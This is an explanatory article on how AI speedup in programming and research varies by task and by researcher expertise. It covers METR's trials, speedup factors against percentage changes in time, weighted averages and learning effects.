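# How AI speedup differs by research task and researcher expertise, and what an average can hide

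## What an average speedup measures

An AI speedup is the change in how fast a person finishes work when they can use an AI tool. Studies of programmers and researchers usually report it as one number, averaged over many tasks and several people. Such a number has practical uses in AI research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies need data on how far AI has automated their research and development to design their safety frameworks, and that policymakers need it to write reporting requirements and set regulatory thresholds that fit the real pace of automation. Developers and policymakers have proposed speedup multiples such as 2x as warning levels. Such a threshold only works if everyone computes the multiple in the same way, and different methods can give quite different results from the same data.

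### Trials of AI access

Nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead, because the two groups may differ in skill or choose different work. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning AI access at random, either to people or to tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines such a trial as one that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome. The effect can be positive, zero or negative, although many writers call it "uplift", which implies improvement. AI organisations also use the word inconsistently. The policy institute RAND means any gain in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. Here it means the gain in a person's output or speed due to AI access.

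A trial can randomize tasks or people. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomized tasks in its early-2025 trial of 16 experienced open-source programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Each programmer listed real pieces of work, forecast how long each would take with and without AI, and only then learned from a simulated coin flip whether AI was allowed on it. Every programmer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between them largely cancel. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. AI can distort looser outcomes, such as lines of code or the number of submitted changes, which can rise when AI writes wordier code or when people split their work into smaller pieces.

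In a trial that randomizes by person, each participant has AI for all tasks or for none. METR (2026) lists this as an alternative design in a February update on its follow-up experiment. Participants then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI have more reason not to take part. The design also has less statistical power, so it is less likely to detect an effect that exists.

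Studies of AI speedup usually compare work done with access to AI and work done without it. The programmers in METR's first trial could ignore the tools if they expected no help from them. They prompted no AI model in 16.4% of the AI-allowed screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled by hand. The measured effect averages over those cases too, so it is not the effect of using AI at every opportunity.

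### Speedup factors, percentages and a misleading minus sign

Two measures of speedup are common. The speedup factor is the time without AI divided by the time with AI, so 2x means half the time and anything below 1x means slower work. The change in completion time is the time with AI divided by the time without AI, minus one. Here a negative number means faster work, so −50% is equivalent to 2x and +100% is equivalent to 0.5x.

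METR reports the second measure and often calls it speedup. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is "a mild abuse of language", since speedup and slowdown refer to rates and their estimate refers to time. The February update gives "a speedup of -18%" for programmers who returned from the first trial, meaning that they needed 18% less time with AI. The table converts METR's three headline estimates into speedup factors.

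| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Speedup factor | The same interval as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x | 0.98x to 0.72x |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x | 1.61x to 0.92x |
| Follow-up, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x | 1.18x to 0.92x |

Some secondary accounts have reversed the meaning of these signs. The March 2026 version of Dubach's (2026) widely sourced blog post, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, reported the result for new recruits as a "-4% slowdown"; by October Dubach had corrected this to a 4% reduction in task time. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) write that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged", and they plot its 18% among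 the slowdowns. That estimate had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. METR (2026) makes the direction clear in its progress report for the same month, which says that the newer data suggest "material acceleration". Both follow-up intervals still include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for other reasons, but neither is a reason to read the minus sign as a slowdown.

A phrase such as "50% faster" is best avoided because readers could take it to mean either half the time (2x) or 1.5 times the pace (33% less time).

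### Why researchers work with logarithms

Task times vary widely, from minutes to hours in METR's first trial, and a single long task can outweigh a dozen short ones in a plain mean. It is also more plausible that a tool shortens tasks by a similar proportion, such as a fifth, than by a fixed amount, such as twenty minutes. Both are reasons to use the logarithms of task times, which turn equal proportional changes into equal differences. Halving the time lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69 and doubling the time raises it by 0.69, whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours.

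Becker and colleagues estimate the effect with this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 for tasks on which the programmer could use AI and 0 for the rest, and β is the difference in average log time between the two groups after using the forecast to adjust for difficulty. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a β of 0.174 corresponds to +19%. The confidence interval is also calculated on the log scale, so it is asymmetric after conversion, extending 17 points below the estimate and 20 points above.

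The forecast term matters because the AI-allowed tasks were, by chance, somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI against 106 for the others. The plain ratio of average times gives a 34% slowdown, and the equation gives 19%. Dividing the plain ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the two forecasts lowers it to about 1.22, so the difference in difficulty seems to explain most of the gap. The rest may well come from the extra weight that long tasks have in a plain mean. The adjustment does not bias the result, because the programmers made their forecasts before the coin flip.

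### One invented week, three averages

The average effect is AI's effect across all the tasks and people in a study, combined using stated weights. A subgroup effect is the effect within one class of tasks or people, such as unfamiliar code or novices. The interaction is the difference between two subgroup effects, and it shows whether AI helps one group more than another.

An example shows how they are related. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week without AI and spends some of that time on experiment scaffolding, the code that supports an experiment, such as data loading, configuration, logging and plotting. The effects in the table are made up, except for the borrowed 19%.

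| Class of task (invented example) | Hours without AI | Speedup factor | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment scaffolding | 8 | 4x | 2 |
| Work in an unfamiliar codebase | 8 | 2x | 4 |
| Familiar core code | 16 | 0.84x (19% longer) | 19.04 |
| Design and interpretation | 8 | 1x | 8 |
| Whole week | 40 | 1.21x | 33.04 |

The same week's work now takes 33.04 hours, a speedup of 40 / 33.04 = 1.21x, or 17.4% less time. No task in the week has a speedup of 1.21x, and the average hides a large difference in AI's effect on scaffolding and familiar core code. On the log scale, the effects on time are −1.39 for scaffolding and +0.17 for core code, a difference of 1.56, so the speedup factor for scaffolding is nearly five times the factor for core code.

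The general formula for the week is

S = 1 / sum(w_i / s_i)

where w_i is the share of time that task class i took before AI and s_i is its speedup factor. In the example the sum is 0.2/4 + 0.2/2 + 0.4/0.84 + 0.2/1 = 0.826, the fraction of the old week that remains, and its reciprocal is 1.21. This is the harmonic mean of the four factors, weighted by time. It is the right average for someone who has a fixed list of work and wants to know how much sooner it will be finished. Slow classes dominate it. If AI did all the scaffolding instantly, the week would still take 31.04 hours, and the speedup would rise only to 1.29x.

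The arithmetic mean of the same factors, with the same weights, is 1.74x. It applies if the researcher instead spends the same hours on each task as before AI: 8 on scaffolding, 8 on unfamiliar code, 16 on core code and 8 on design. The output of those 40 hours would have taken about 69 hours without AI, but it includes four times as much scaffolding as before and 16% less core code. Few projects could use that combination, so 1.74x is a poor guide to how much faster the research advances.

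The geometric mean, the average proportional effect, is 1.41x. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the factors and converting back, and a regression on log times produces something close to it. If the researcher's week consisted of 40 one-hour tasks and a trial randomized tasks like these in large numbers, the equation above would give about 29% less time, although the whole list takes only 17% less. Becker and colleagues note that exp(β) equals the ratio of average times provided that the error term is independent of whether AI was allowed. A tool with the same proportional effect on every task meets that condition, but one that quadruples speed on some tasks and slows others does not. The regression also counts every task equally, whether it is a ten-minute fix or a two-hour feature, so participants who complete many tasks count more than those who complete few.

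With the same weights, the harmonic mean is never above the geometric mean, and the geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean. The three are equal only when every class has the same speedup. They differ more as the speedups vary more between classes, so the choice of average matters most when a single number is least informative.

Percentage changes in completion time also have to be weighted by the hours that each class of task took before AI. With those weights, the four changes (−75%, −50%, +19% and 0%) average to −17.4%, which is correct for the week. Without them, the average is −26.5%, which describes neither the week nor any task in it. Averaging the speedup factors first and converting afterwards also gives the wrong answer, because 1.74x would convert to 42% less time. Becker and colleagues met a version of this problem when they asked expert forecasters for a speedup factor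 and reported the answers as changes in time. They point out that a forecaster's best guess for a ratio need not be the reciprocal of the same forecaster's best guess for the inverse ratio.

### Different tasks, different average

The average speedup can change even when the speedup on each task stays the same, because researchers divide their time differently. A second invented researcher has the same tools and the same four speedup factors as the first, but spends 2 hours on scaffolding, 2 in unfamiliar code, 28 in familiar core code and 8 on design. With the tools, this 40-hour week takes 42.82 hours, a speedup factor of 0.93x. A third researcher, with 16 hours of scaffolding and 8 hours of each other type of work, finishes in 25.52 hours, a factor of 1.57x. Three trials, each based on one of these weeks, would measure a modest gain, a loss and a large gain, even though the tools have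 the same effect on each task for all three researchers.

Comparisons between real groups have this ambiguity. The new recruits in METR's follow-up came from a wider range of projects than the returning programmers, including smaller and less mature ones. The gap between −4% and −18% therefore reflects differences in the work, differences in the people, and a good deal of chance.

Using AI can also change which tasks people do. Some participants in the follow-up told METR that they attempted different types of tasks once they had coding agents, tools that carry out programming work with little step-by-step direction. Suppose the first researcher spends the 6.96 hours saved on more scaffolding, at 4x. The 40-hour week then holds work that would have taken 67.84 hours without AI, and the apparent speedup rises from 1.21x to 1.70x. But the researcher would never have done the extra scaffolding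 by hand, presumably because it was not worth the hours. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value they create with AI, as well as how long the same tasks would have taken without it. The distinction also matters when interpreting the very large savings reported from coding agents. In an analysis of transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated time savings of roughly 1.5x to 13x on tasks done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and treated the figure as a soft upper bound on the staff's true uplift. The estimate covers only the tasks that they chose to hand to the agent.

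## How the effect varies with the task

There are good reasons to expect AI to save more time on some tasks than others, and trials show signs of such differences. But few trials were designed to compare types of task, so much of the evidence comes from comparing separate studies, which also differ in their participants and AI tools.

### Why AI helps more with some tasks

A programmer who changes a piece of code has to work out what to change, write the new code and check it. Using an AI tool adds other work: describing the task, waiting for the output and reading it. If the output turns out to be unusable, the programmer still has to do the task by hand. A simple model combines these costs:

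time with AI = c + (1 − a) × T

AI saves time on a task only if c is less than a × T, where c is the time spent prompting, waiting and checking, a is the probability that the output is good enough to use, and T is the time the task takes without AI.

If c is 15 minutes and a is 44%, a maintainer who knows the code and needs 30 minutes without AI would need 31.8 minutes with it, a speedup factor of 0.94x. A newcomer who needs two hours for the same change would need 82.2 minutes, a factor of 1.46x. The value of a is borrowed from METR's early-2025 trial, where Becker and colleagues report that programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the outputs their AI editor generated. That rate describes single outputs, not whole tasks.

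The newcomer spends most of the extra time finding the right file, reading documentation, and learning which functions already exist. An AI tool can often find this information in seconds. The maintainer already knows most of it, so the tool saves little searching, though even maintainers may not know everything in their own project. A programmer in METR's trial told the researchers that Cursor, the AI editor, had found a helper function in his codebase "that I didn't even know existed".

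Newcomers are also worse at judging whether the output is right. If this raises their checking time, c, from 15 minutes to 45, their time with AI rises to 112.2 minutes and the speedup falls to 1.07x. Unfamiliar work therefore offers more time to save but takes longer to check, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect will be larger.

Language models learn from existing code, so they are more likely to produce usable output when thousands of people have already written something similar. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers web requests, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, took 55.8% less time, a speedup of about 2.3x. Becker and colleagues object that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles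 a lot of the models' training data. The programmers were also starting a small new project and could see the automatic tests their code had to pass. All these features favour AI, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

The 2022 Copilot experiment found a large speedup, while METR's trial found a slowdown three years later, even though its programmers used much stronger tools. Progress in AI cannot explain a difference in that direction, so the explanation must lie in the tasks, the people or the way the studies measured time.

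AI helps less when a task depends on unwritten knowledge. People who have maintained a project for years know where a change belongs, which odd-looking line keeps old data working and what reviewers will object to, but they have rarely written any of it down. One of METR's programmers complained that the AI made its edits in the wrong place. Another said that the model lacked information about a "weird case of backwards compatibility" that was very hard to explain to it. Putting this knowledge in a prompt takes time, which raises c, and leaving it out lowers a.

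Checking AI-generated code can take only seconds or minutes when a test suite, or a known number that the code should produce, can show whether it works. Many projects require more than working code. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often implement the core of a task from the trial's projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only ran tests might count such work as a success, but a maintainer would still have to finish it. In the trial, 75% of the programmers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

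### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's trial in the first half of 2025 tested AI on work with few of the features that favour it. The 16 programmers contributed to open-source projects such as scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell language. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers had worked on their own project for an average of five years and had made about 1,500 commits, or recorded changes, to it.

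The programmers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks were real bug fixes, new features and similar changes, and each went through the project's usual review. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. With AI allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so METR gave everyone basic training.

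The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39% and 38%. The programmers were free to stop using AI, so their mistaken belief that it made them faster helps explain how it could slow them down.

Becker and colleagues still found a slowdown when they changed the analysis. The programmers reported their own working time, so the researchers checked it against the length of the screen recordings. On the same tasks, the two measures gave slowdowns of 24% and 25%. About 12% of the tasks had not been through review when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate the time that later corrections would take. Even extreme assumptions about that time gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. Programmers who finished every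 task on their list had a slowdown of 21%, so abandoned tasks don't seem to explain the result either.

The recordings also show that, with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is roughly 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting. These shares are approximate, because METR labelled the shorter recordings first.

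Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output, and the projects' unwritten knowledge. They describe this analysis as speculative because the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly. The last four causes do fit the simple model, since familiarity makes T smaller and the other three raise c or lower a.

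The result dates from early 2025, and METR's follow-up later that year, with newer tools, points towards a speedup. The trial also covered only part of a maintainer's work, leaving out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. METR asked the programmers to split tasks that would take more than two hours, and one said the tasks came "from the small end" of his normal range. Even for these 16 people, the 19% is an average over only implementation work on well-defined changes.

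### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks within the trial

Before learning whether they could use AI on a task, programmers in the second half of the trial rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on tasks rated 4 or 5 than on the rest. They call this moderate evidence. They chose the cutoff to make the two groups similar in size, and had ratings for only about half of the tasks.

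The ratings describe task familiarity, meaning how often somebody has done this kind of task. A developer who has maintained a codebase for ten years can still be writing their first frontend test. Codebase familiarity, or how well somebody knows the particular code, was high for almost everyone in the trial, so the trial provides no direct evidence about people working in a codebase that is new to them. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with a substantial speedup for such people, which is a reasonable extrapolation, but they did not measure it.

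The programmers also rated each task's need for outside references, from 1 (they needed extensive documentation) to 3 (they could do the task entirely from memory). The paper reports a larger slowdown on tasks with low need, but it describes the groups backwards, classing ratings of 1 and 2 as low need and a rating of 3 as high need. If the mistake is only in the description of the cutoff, AI slowed people down more on tasks that they could do from memory. If the analysis also used the reversed labels, AI slowed them down more on tasks that required outside references.

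A mistake in the description seems more likely. The intended finding agrees with the result for task experience and with the programmers' own accounts. The reverse would be odd, since experts usually need to look up less. But the revised paper still contains the contradiction, so the finding adds little until someone checks it against the data. Even then, it would not be fully independent evidence, because the two ratings probably overlap a good deal.

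Another comparison avoids this problem by using the programmers' forecasts, made before the coin flip, of how much time AI would save on each task. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown shrank steadily as the predicted saving rose, and that there was no slowdown on tasks with the largest predicted savings, about a third or more. The programmers were therefore wrong about the average but had some idea of which tasks suited AI. This is perhaps the best evidence in the trial that the effect varied, since the forecasts combine everything the programmers knew about a task. It does not identify the cause, since a programmer might predict a large saving because the task is unfamiliar or repetitive, or because the change is easy to test.

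All these comparisons come from a regression that allows the effect of AI to differ between groups. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial lacked the statistical power for many such comparisons. The results suggest patterns worth testing again, but they don't provide reliable speedup factors for each type of task.

The programmers' comments fit the ratings. One was working for the first time with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at set points in a programmer's workflow, and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another did not know how to write a particular frontend test and got a working solution from Cursor on the third request. A third, who described maintaining a very specialised part of a codebase, said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". The three hours are only a guess, because the programmer did not also do the task without AI.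 The programmers as a group misjudged the effect of AI, believing it had shortened their work by 20% when it had lengthened it by 19%.

### Reproducing results from other people's code

Researchers often need to run the code behind someone else's paper to see whether it gives the published result. They have to install the right versions of old software, find the right script among many and fix whatever has broken since publication. Most of this work involves unfamiliar code and has an outcome that is easy to check, so it should suit AI well. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small randomized experiment.

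The researchers started with CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results from a paper's code and data. The best agent completed all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark. A perfect score shows that an agent can do the work, but it does not measure how much time the agent saves a person. To measure that, the researchers ran an experiment with ten machine learning papers and ten social science papers, and did not limit the selection to papers known to be reproducible. They picked one published result from each paper as the target.

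The participants were five of the researchers. Each attempted ten papers they had not seen before, five with an agent and five without, and two or three people attempted each paper. The assignment was random, but every paper had to have at least one attempt with an agent and one without. The agent was OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.4. Without it, participants could search the web but not use generative AI or AI search summaries. Each attempt had a three-hour limit.

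The 25 manual sessions took an estimated 2.11 times as long as the 25 sessions with an agent, so working with an agent took about 53% less time. The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of session length that adjusts separately for each paper and each participant, so that a hard paper or a fast worker does not distort the comparison. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6x to 2.8x, which is wide but excludes both a slowdown and a tenfold average speedup.

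Five of the manual sessions reached the three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with an agent did. The analysis counts those five as three hours long, although the work was unfinished. Nadgir and colleagues point out that this makes the speedup look smaller than it was. If all five had needed six hours, the estimate would rise to about 2.4x, leaving aside the adjustments for papers and participants.

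The time limit lowers the measured average speedup and also makes the speedups look more alike than they are, because it reduces the largest ones and leaves small ones unchanged. Suppose that one paper takes six hours by hand and half an hour with an agent. The true speedup is 12x, but the experiment can record only 6x. A paper that takes 40 minutes by hand and 20 with an agent is still recorded as 2x.

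The experiment and METR's trial also measured different kinds of time. METR asked programmers to count only their active work. Nadgir and colleagues measured the time from the start of a session to its end, minus breaks, which includes waiting for the paper's code to run. If a two-hour manual session includes a 30-minute calculation that the agent can do little to shorten, even an instant agent could achieve a speedup of no more than 4x. But participants reported that the agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 sessions, apart from two setup steps reserved for people. Someone who can do something else during those sessions cuts their working time by more than a factor of 2.11.

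Participants with an agent matched the published value, exactly or within a set tolerance, in 18 of 25 sessions, compared with 15 of 25 without one. Five of the ten manual failures were sessions that ran out of time. Among sessions that ended within the limit, the success rate was 72% with an agent and 75% without, but leaving out the sessions that ran out of time favors manual work, because they probably involved harder papers. All ten social science papers and eight of the ten machine learning papers had at least one attempt that matched the published value. Nadgir and colleagues did not have enough data to investigate whether the speedup differed between fields, and they warn that the agent might help a lot in some fields and not in others.

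After each session with an agent, participants marked where it had added value. Their answers are the closest thing in the experiment to a breakdown by task.

| Where the agent added value | Sessions, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Setting up the software environment | 25 |
| Running the code | 23 |
| Identifying the main scripts | 20 |
| Reading the instructions and related files quickly | 19 |
| Downloading data | 17 |
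| Debugging errors from the original code | 14 |
| Choosing the best change to make the code run | 10 |
| Catching possible problems early | 8 |
| Finding a more efficient approach | 8 |
| Finding and fixing outdated code or requirements | 7 |
| Interpreting intermediate results | 6 |

Setup and search rank first in the table and interpretation ranks last, as one would expect if AI mainly saves people from looking things up and trying alternatives. However, the table counts sessions, not minutes, and some steps did not come up every time. For example, the agent can't fix outdated code in a session that has none. Obstacles follow a similar pattern in the agent's logs. Of the 122 problems that interrupted its work, 74 arose during setup, 40 while running the code and only 8 while extracting or reporting results. The agent had to rebuild an older set of Python software to reproduce one paper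 and go back to an older version of R for another.

When people had to step in, the problem was often about what the task required. One agent ran the code on the wrong sample of data. Another used the settings in the code repository instead of those in the paper. A third worked out that training 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days and stopped to ask. The participant and the agent then agreed to use models the original researchers had already trained. Another participant noted that the agent could have saved over half an hour by following the paper's installation instructions from the start.

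Unfamiliar code may not explain the whole difference between METR's 0.84x and this 2.11x, because the agent in the second experiment was also about a year newer and could work alone for long periods. The participants were study authors who knew which condition they were in and may have wanted a particular result. They selected papers with Python or R code, available data and an expected running time below 45 minutes. The machine-learning papers had all won awards and may have had better documentation than most. These papers were therefore probably easier than average for both people and agents to reproduce, so the selection could have raised or lowered the speedup.

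### Learning a new library

AI may not speed up a task just because the person is unfamiliar with it, as when a programmer is learning a new library. In the interviews and survey for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 survey respondents reported using AI to learn new technologies, and one participant was "more willing to use new tooling" because of it. But a high proportion of respondents also said that AI made the learning curve steeper when they tried to understand a new technology.

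Shen and Tamkin tested the idea in a 2026 randomized study at Anthropic of professional software engineers using a Python library new to them. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares experiments of this kind, the engineers with AI did not finish significantly faster than those without it. They also scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The speed result does not rule out a modest gain, but it counts against the claim that AI always speeds up unfamiliar work a lot.

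AI halved the time needed to reproduce a paper but made little difference here, perhaps partly because the reproduction experiment used a newer and more independent agent. Another likely reason is that the reproduction task required less understanding. Participants needed a number, and they could let the agent produce it without understanding the code. Nadgir and colleagues list this as a limitation, since people who reproduce a result by hand also learn about the code, the data and the paper. Engineers who want to understand a library have to read and think about what the AI gives them, which takes time. Screen recordings from Shen and Tamkin's study are consistent with this explanation. Engineers who engaged with the AI's answers tended to learn more than those who delegated the work. However, they chose for themselves how to use the tool, so other differences between them could explain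 the pattern.

Time savings can also come with lower retention. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI assistance with 26 who did not. On one task, the students with AI took 5.9 minutes on average and the others took 11.4, a speedup of 1.9x. Right after the session, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of those without it. On a later quiz, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the other group.

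Such losses matter for measuring speedup because a researcher is new to a library only once but can lose time on every later task with it. If AI saves a researcher 15 minutes on the first task with a new library, but the researcher learns less and needs three extra minutes on each later task, the saving is gone after five more tasks. A trial that times only first tasks would still show a speedup, even if it covered many libraries.

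Using AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Whether AI speeds up unfamiliar work in the long run may therefore depend on how people use it as much as on the task.

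### Engineering and research judgement

Research also includes work that no test suite can check, such as deciding which experiment would answer a question and whether the result is convincing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies of this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

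The original authors are well placed to recognise a weak answer to their own question, but they may also favour their own approach. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and they do not measure how much an agent speeds up a researcher who works with it. A person might have corrected the agents' poor choices early and still saved most of the engineering time. The cases do show that, within one project, agents can complete the engineering and still reach conclusions that experts would not accept.

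Direct evidence is missing for the more detailed task categories that would be useful in planning research. No 2026 trial seems to randomize AI access separately for boilerplate, experiment scaffolding, debugging and design and report a speedup for each. METR's early-2025 trial came close to having the data for a similar comparison, because programmers labelled every task as a bug fix, a new feature, exploration or a refactor (a reorganisation of code that keeps its behaviour). But the comparisons that Becker and colleagues published cover familiarity, forecasts and use of the tools, not these labels.

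The best indirect evidence on boilerplate is probably the HTTP server experiment, but it dates from 2022 and its participants wrote a small, complete program rather than repetitive code inside a larger project. For experiment scaffolding, the reproduction study covers some of the same skills, such as configuring software and preparing data. However, its participants ran code that someone else had already written, so they did not have to build the supporting code for a new experiment.

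The evidence on debugging is somewhat better, though it still doesn't measure speedup. In the reproduction study, the agent and a person working by hand ran into the same type of obstacle on the same paper 39 times. The agent recovered more fully in 11 cases, the person did in 6, and 22 were ties. Most of the obstacles involved installation and old software, where an error message usually shows that something is wrong. A bug that silently changes an experiment's result is harder to notice, and an agent that is good at getting code to run may not be as good at finding one.

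There is even less evidence on design. METR's trial left out design discussions, the reproduction study fixed its targets in advance, and the two case studies of open-ended research had no comparison with people. Any speedup factor for design, including 1x, is currently an assumption.

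## How the effect varies with the researcher's expertise

Two people can give the same task to the same AI tool and save very different amounts of time. Several well-known studies found the largest gains among the least experienced workers. The evidence for this pattern among programmers is weaker than it appears in many summaries, which present the pattern as a rule. "Experience" also covers several kinds of expertise, which can change the speedup in opposite directions.

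### Three kinds of expertise

General skill, which studies often approximate by seniority, is how good someone is at the work overall. Codebase familiarity, introduced above, is specific to one project. Tool experience is how practised someone is with AI tools, including knowing what to hand over, how to describe it, and when to give up and do it by hand. An engineer who changes employer keeps their general skill and tool experience but has to build codebase familiarity again.

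The earlier cost model for tasks also works for people. Dividing the time without AI, T, by the time with AI gives

speedup factor = 1 / (c/T + 1 − a)

so the speedup depends on a, the chance of usable output, and on the ratio of c, the time spent on using the AI, to T. Skilled people need less time without AI, but they also check its output faster. If their skill cuts both times by a third, their speedup is the same as a novice's. Codebase familiarity probably reduces T more than c, because even a maintainer has to write the prompt and wait, so it lowers the speedup. Tool experience reduces c and raises a without changing T, which increases the speedup.

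In the invented example below, each kind of expertise cuts *c* by a third. General skill also cuts *T* by a third, codebase familiarity halves *T*, and tool experience raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Invented programmer | T (minutes) | c (minutes) | a | Minutes with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice in every respect | 120 | 30 | 0.5 | 90 | 1.33x |
| General skill only | 80 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 1.33x |
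| Codebase familiarity only | 60 | 20 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.20x |
| Tool experience only | 120 | 20 | 0.6 | 68 | 1.76x |
| General skill and codebase familiarity | 40 | 13.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 1.20x |
| All three | 40 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 24.9 | 1.61x |

A trial comparing the novice with a skilled maintainer who had never used AI would show a larger speedup for the novice, 1.33x compared with 1.20x. If the maintainer had a year's practice with the tool, the maintainer's speedup would be larger, at 1.61x. The maintainer could accurately be described as "senior" in both trials, so that label alone doesn't show who would benefit more from AI.

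Real groups are mixed in the same way. The 16 programmers in METR's early-2025 trial typically had more than a decade of experience, and Becker and colleagues report that they had worked on their projects for an average of 59% of the projects' lifetimes. Nearly all had used language models, but typically for only tens to hundreds of hours, and most were new to Cursor. They were closest to the fifth row of the table, so their slowdown doesn't show the effect of seniority alone.

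### Customer support and the novice advantage

The best-known evidence that novices gain most comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant. The workers answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat, and the assistant suggested replies that they could use, change or ignore. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average.

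The gain depended heavily on the worker's skill and experience. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Workers in their first month, who typically started at about 1.8 resolutions per hour, gained about 0.7, but those with more than a year in the job had no measurable gain. The researchers adjusted for time in the job when comparing skill levels, and for skill when comparing time in the job, so each seems to reduce the gain separately, which few other studies can show.

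A good explanation is that the company's developers trained the assistant on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. New workers therefore received suggestions based on the habits of their best colleagues, while the best workers received suggestions based on their own. Workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while others needed eight to ten months. Some of this may have been real learning, since workers who had used the system for several months still finished chats faster during breakdowns than before they had it. However, breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy.

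Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that less skilled and less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality. The best workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly, possibly because they sometimes accepted an adequate suggestion when they could have written something better.

Managers decided who received the assistant and when, so this was not a randomized trial, although a small randomized pilot with about 50 workers had similar results. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14%, and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers. Both sets of figures are cited, but they differ too little to matter here.

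Workers with more than a year in the job also followed a smaller share of the assistant's suggestions at first, 30% compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but the rates converged after about five months. A short trial could therefore understate what experienced people would eventually gain. However, they may also have ignored suggestions because they had less use for them. The most skilled workers gained little even though they came to follow more suggestions over time.

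### Three company trials with 4,867 developers

For programmers, the main evidence comes from three randomized trials of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the trials, which after exclusions covered 1,521 developers at Microsoft, 316 at the consulting company Accenture and 3,030 at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group access several months before everyone else. The manufacturer gave all its teams access within about six weeks, in random order.

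The main outcome was the number of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project's code) a developer completed per week. Many developers never tried Copilot, so the researchers used the random assignment to estimate its effect on people who adopted it because they had been offered it. In this group, Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26%. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

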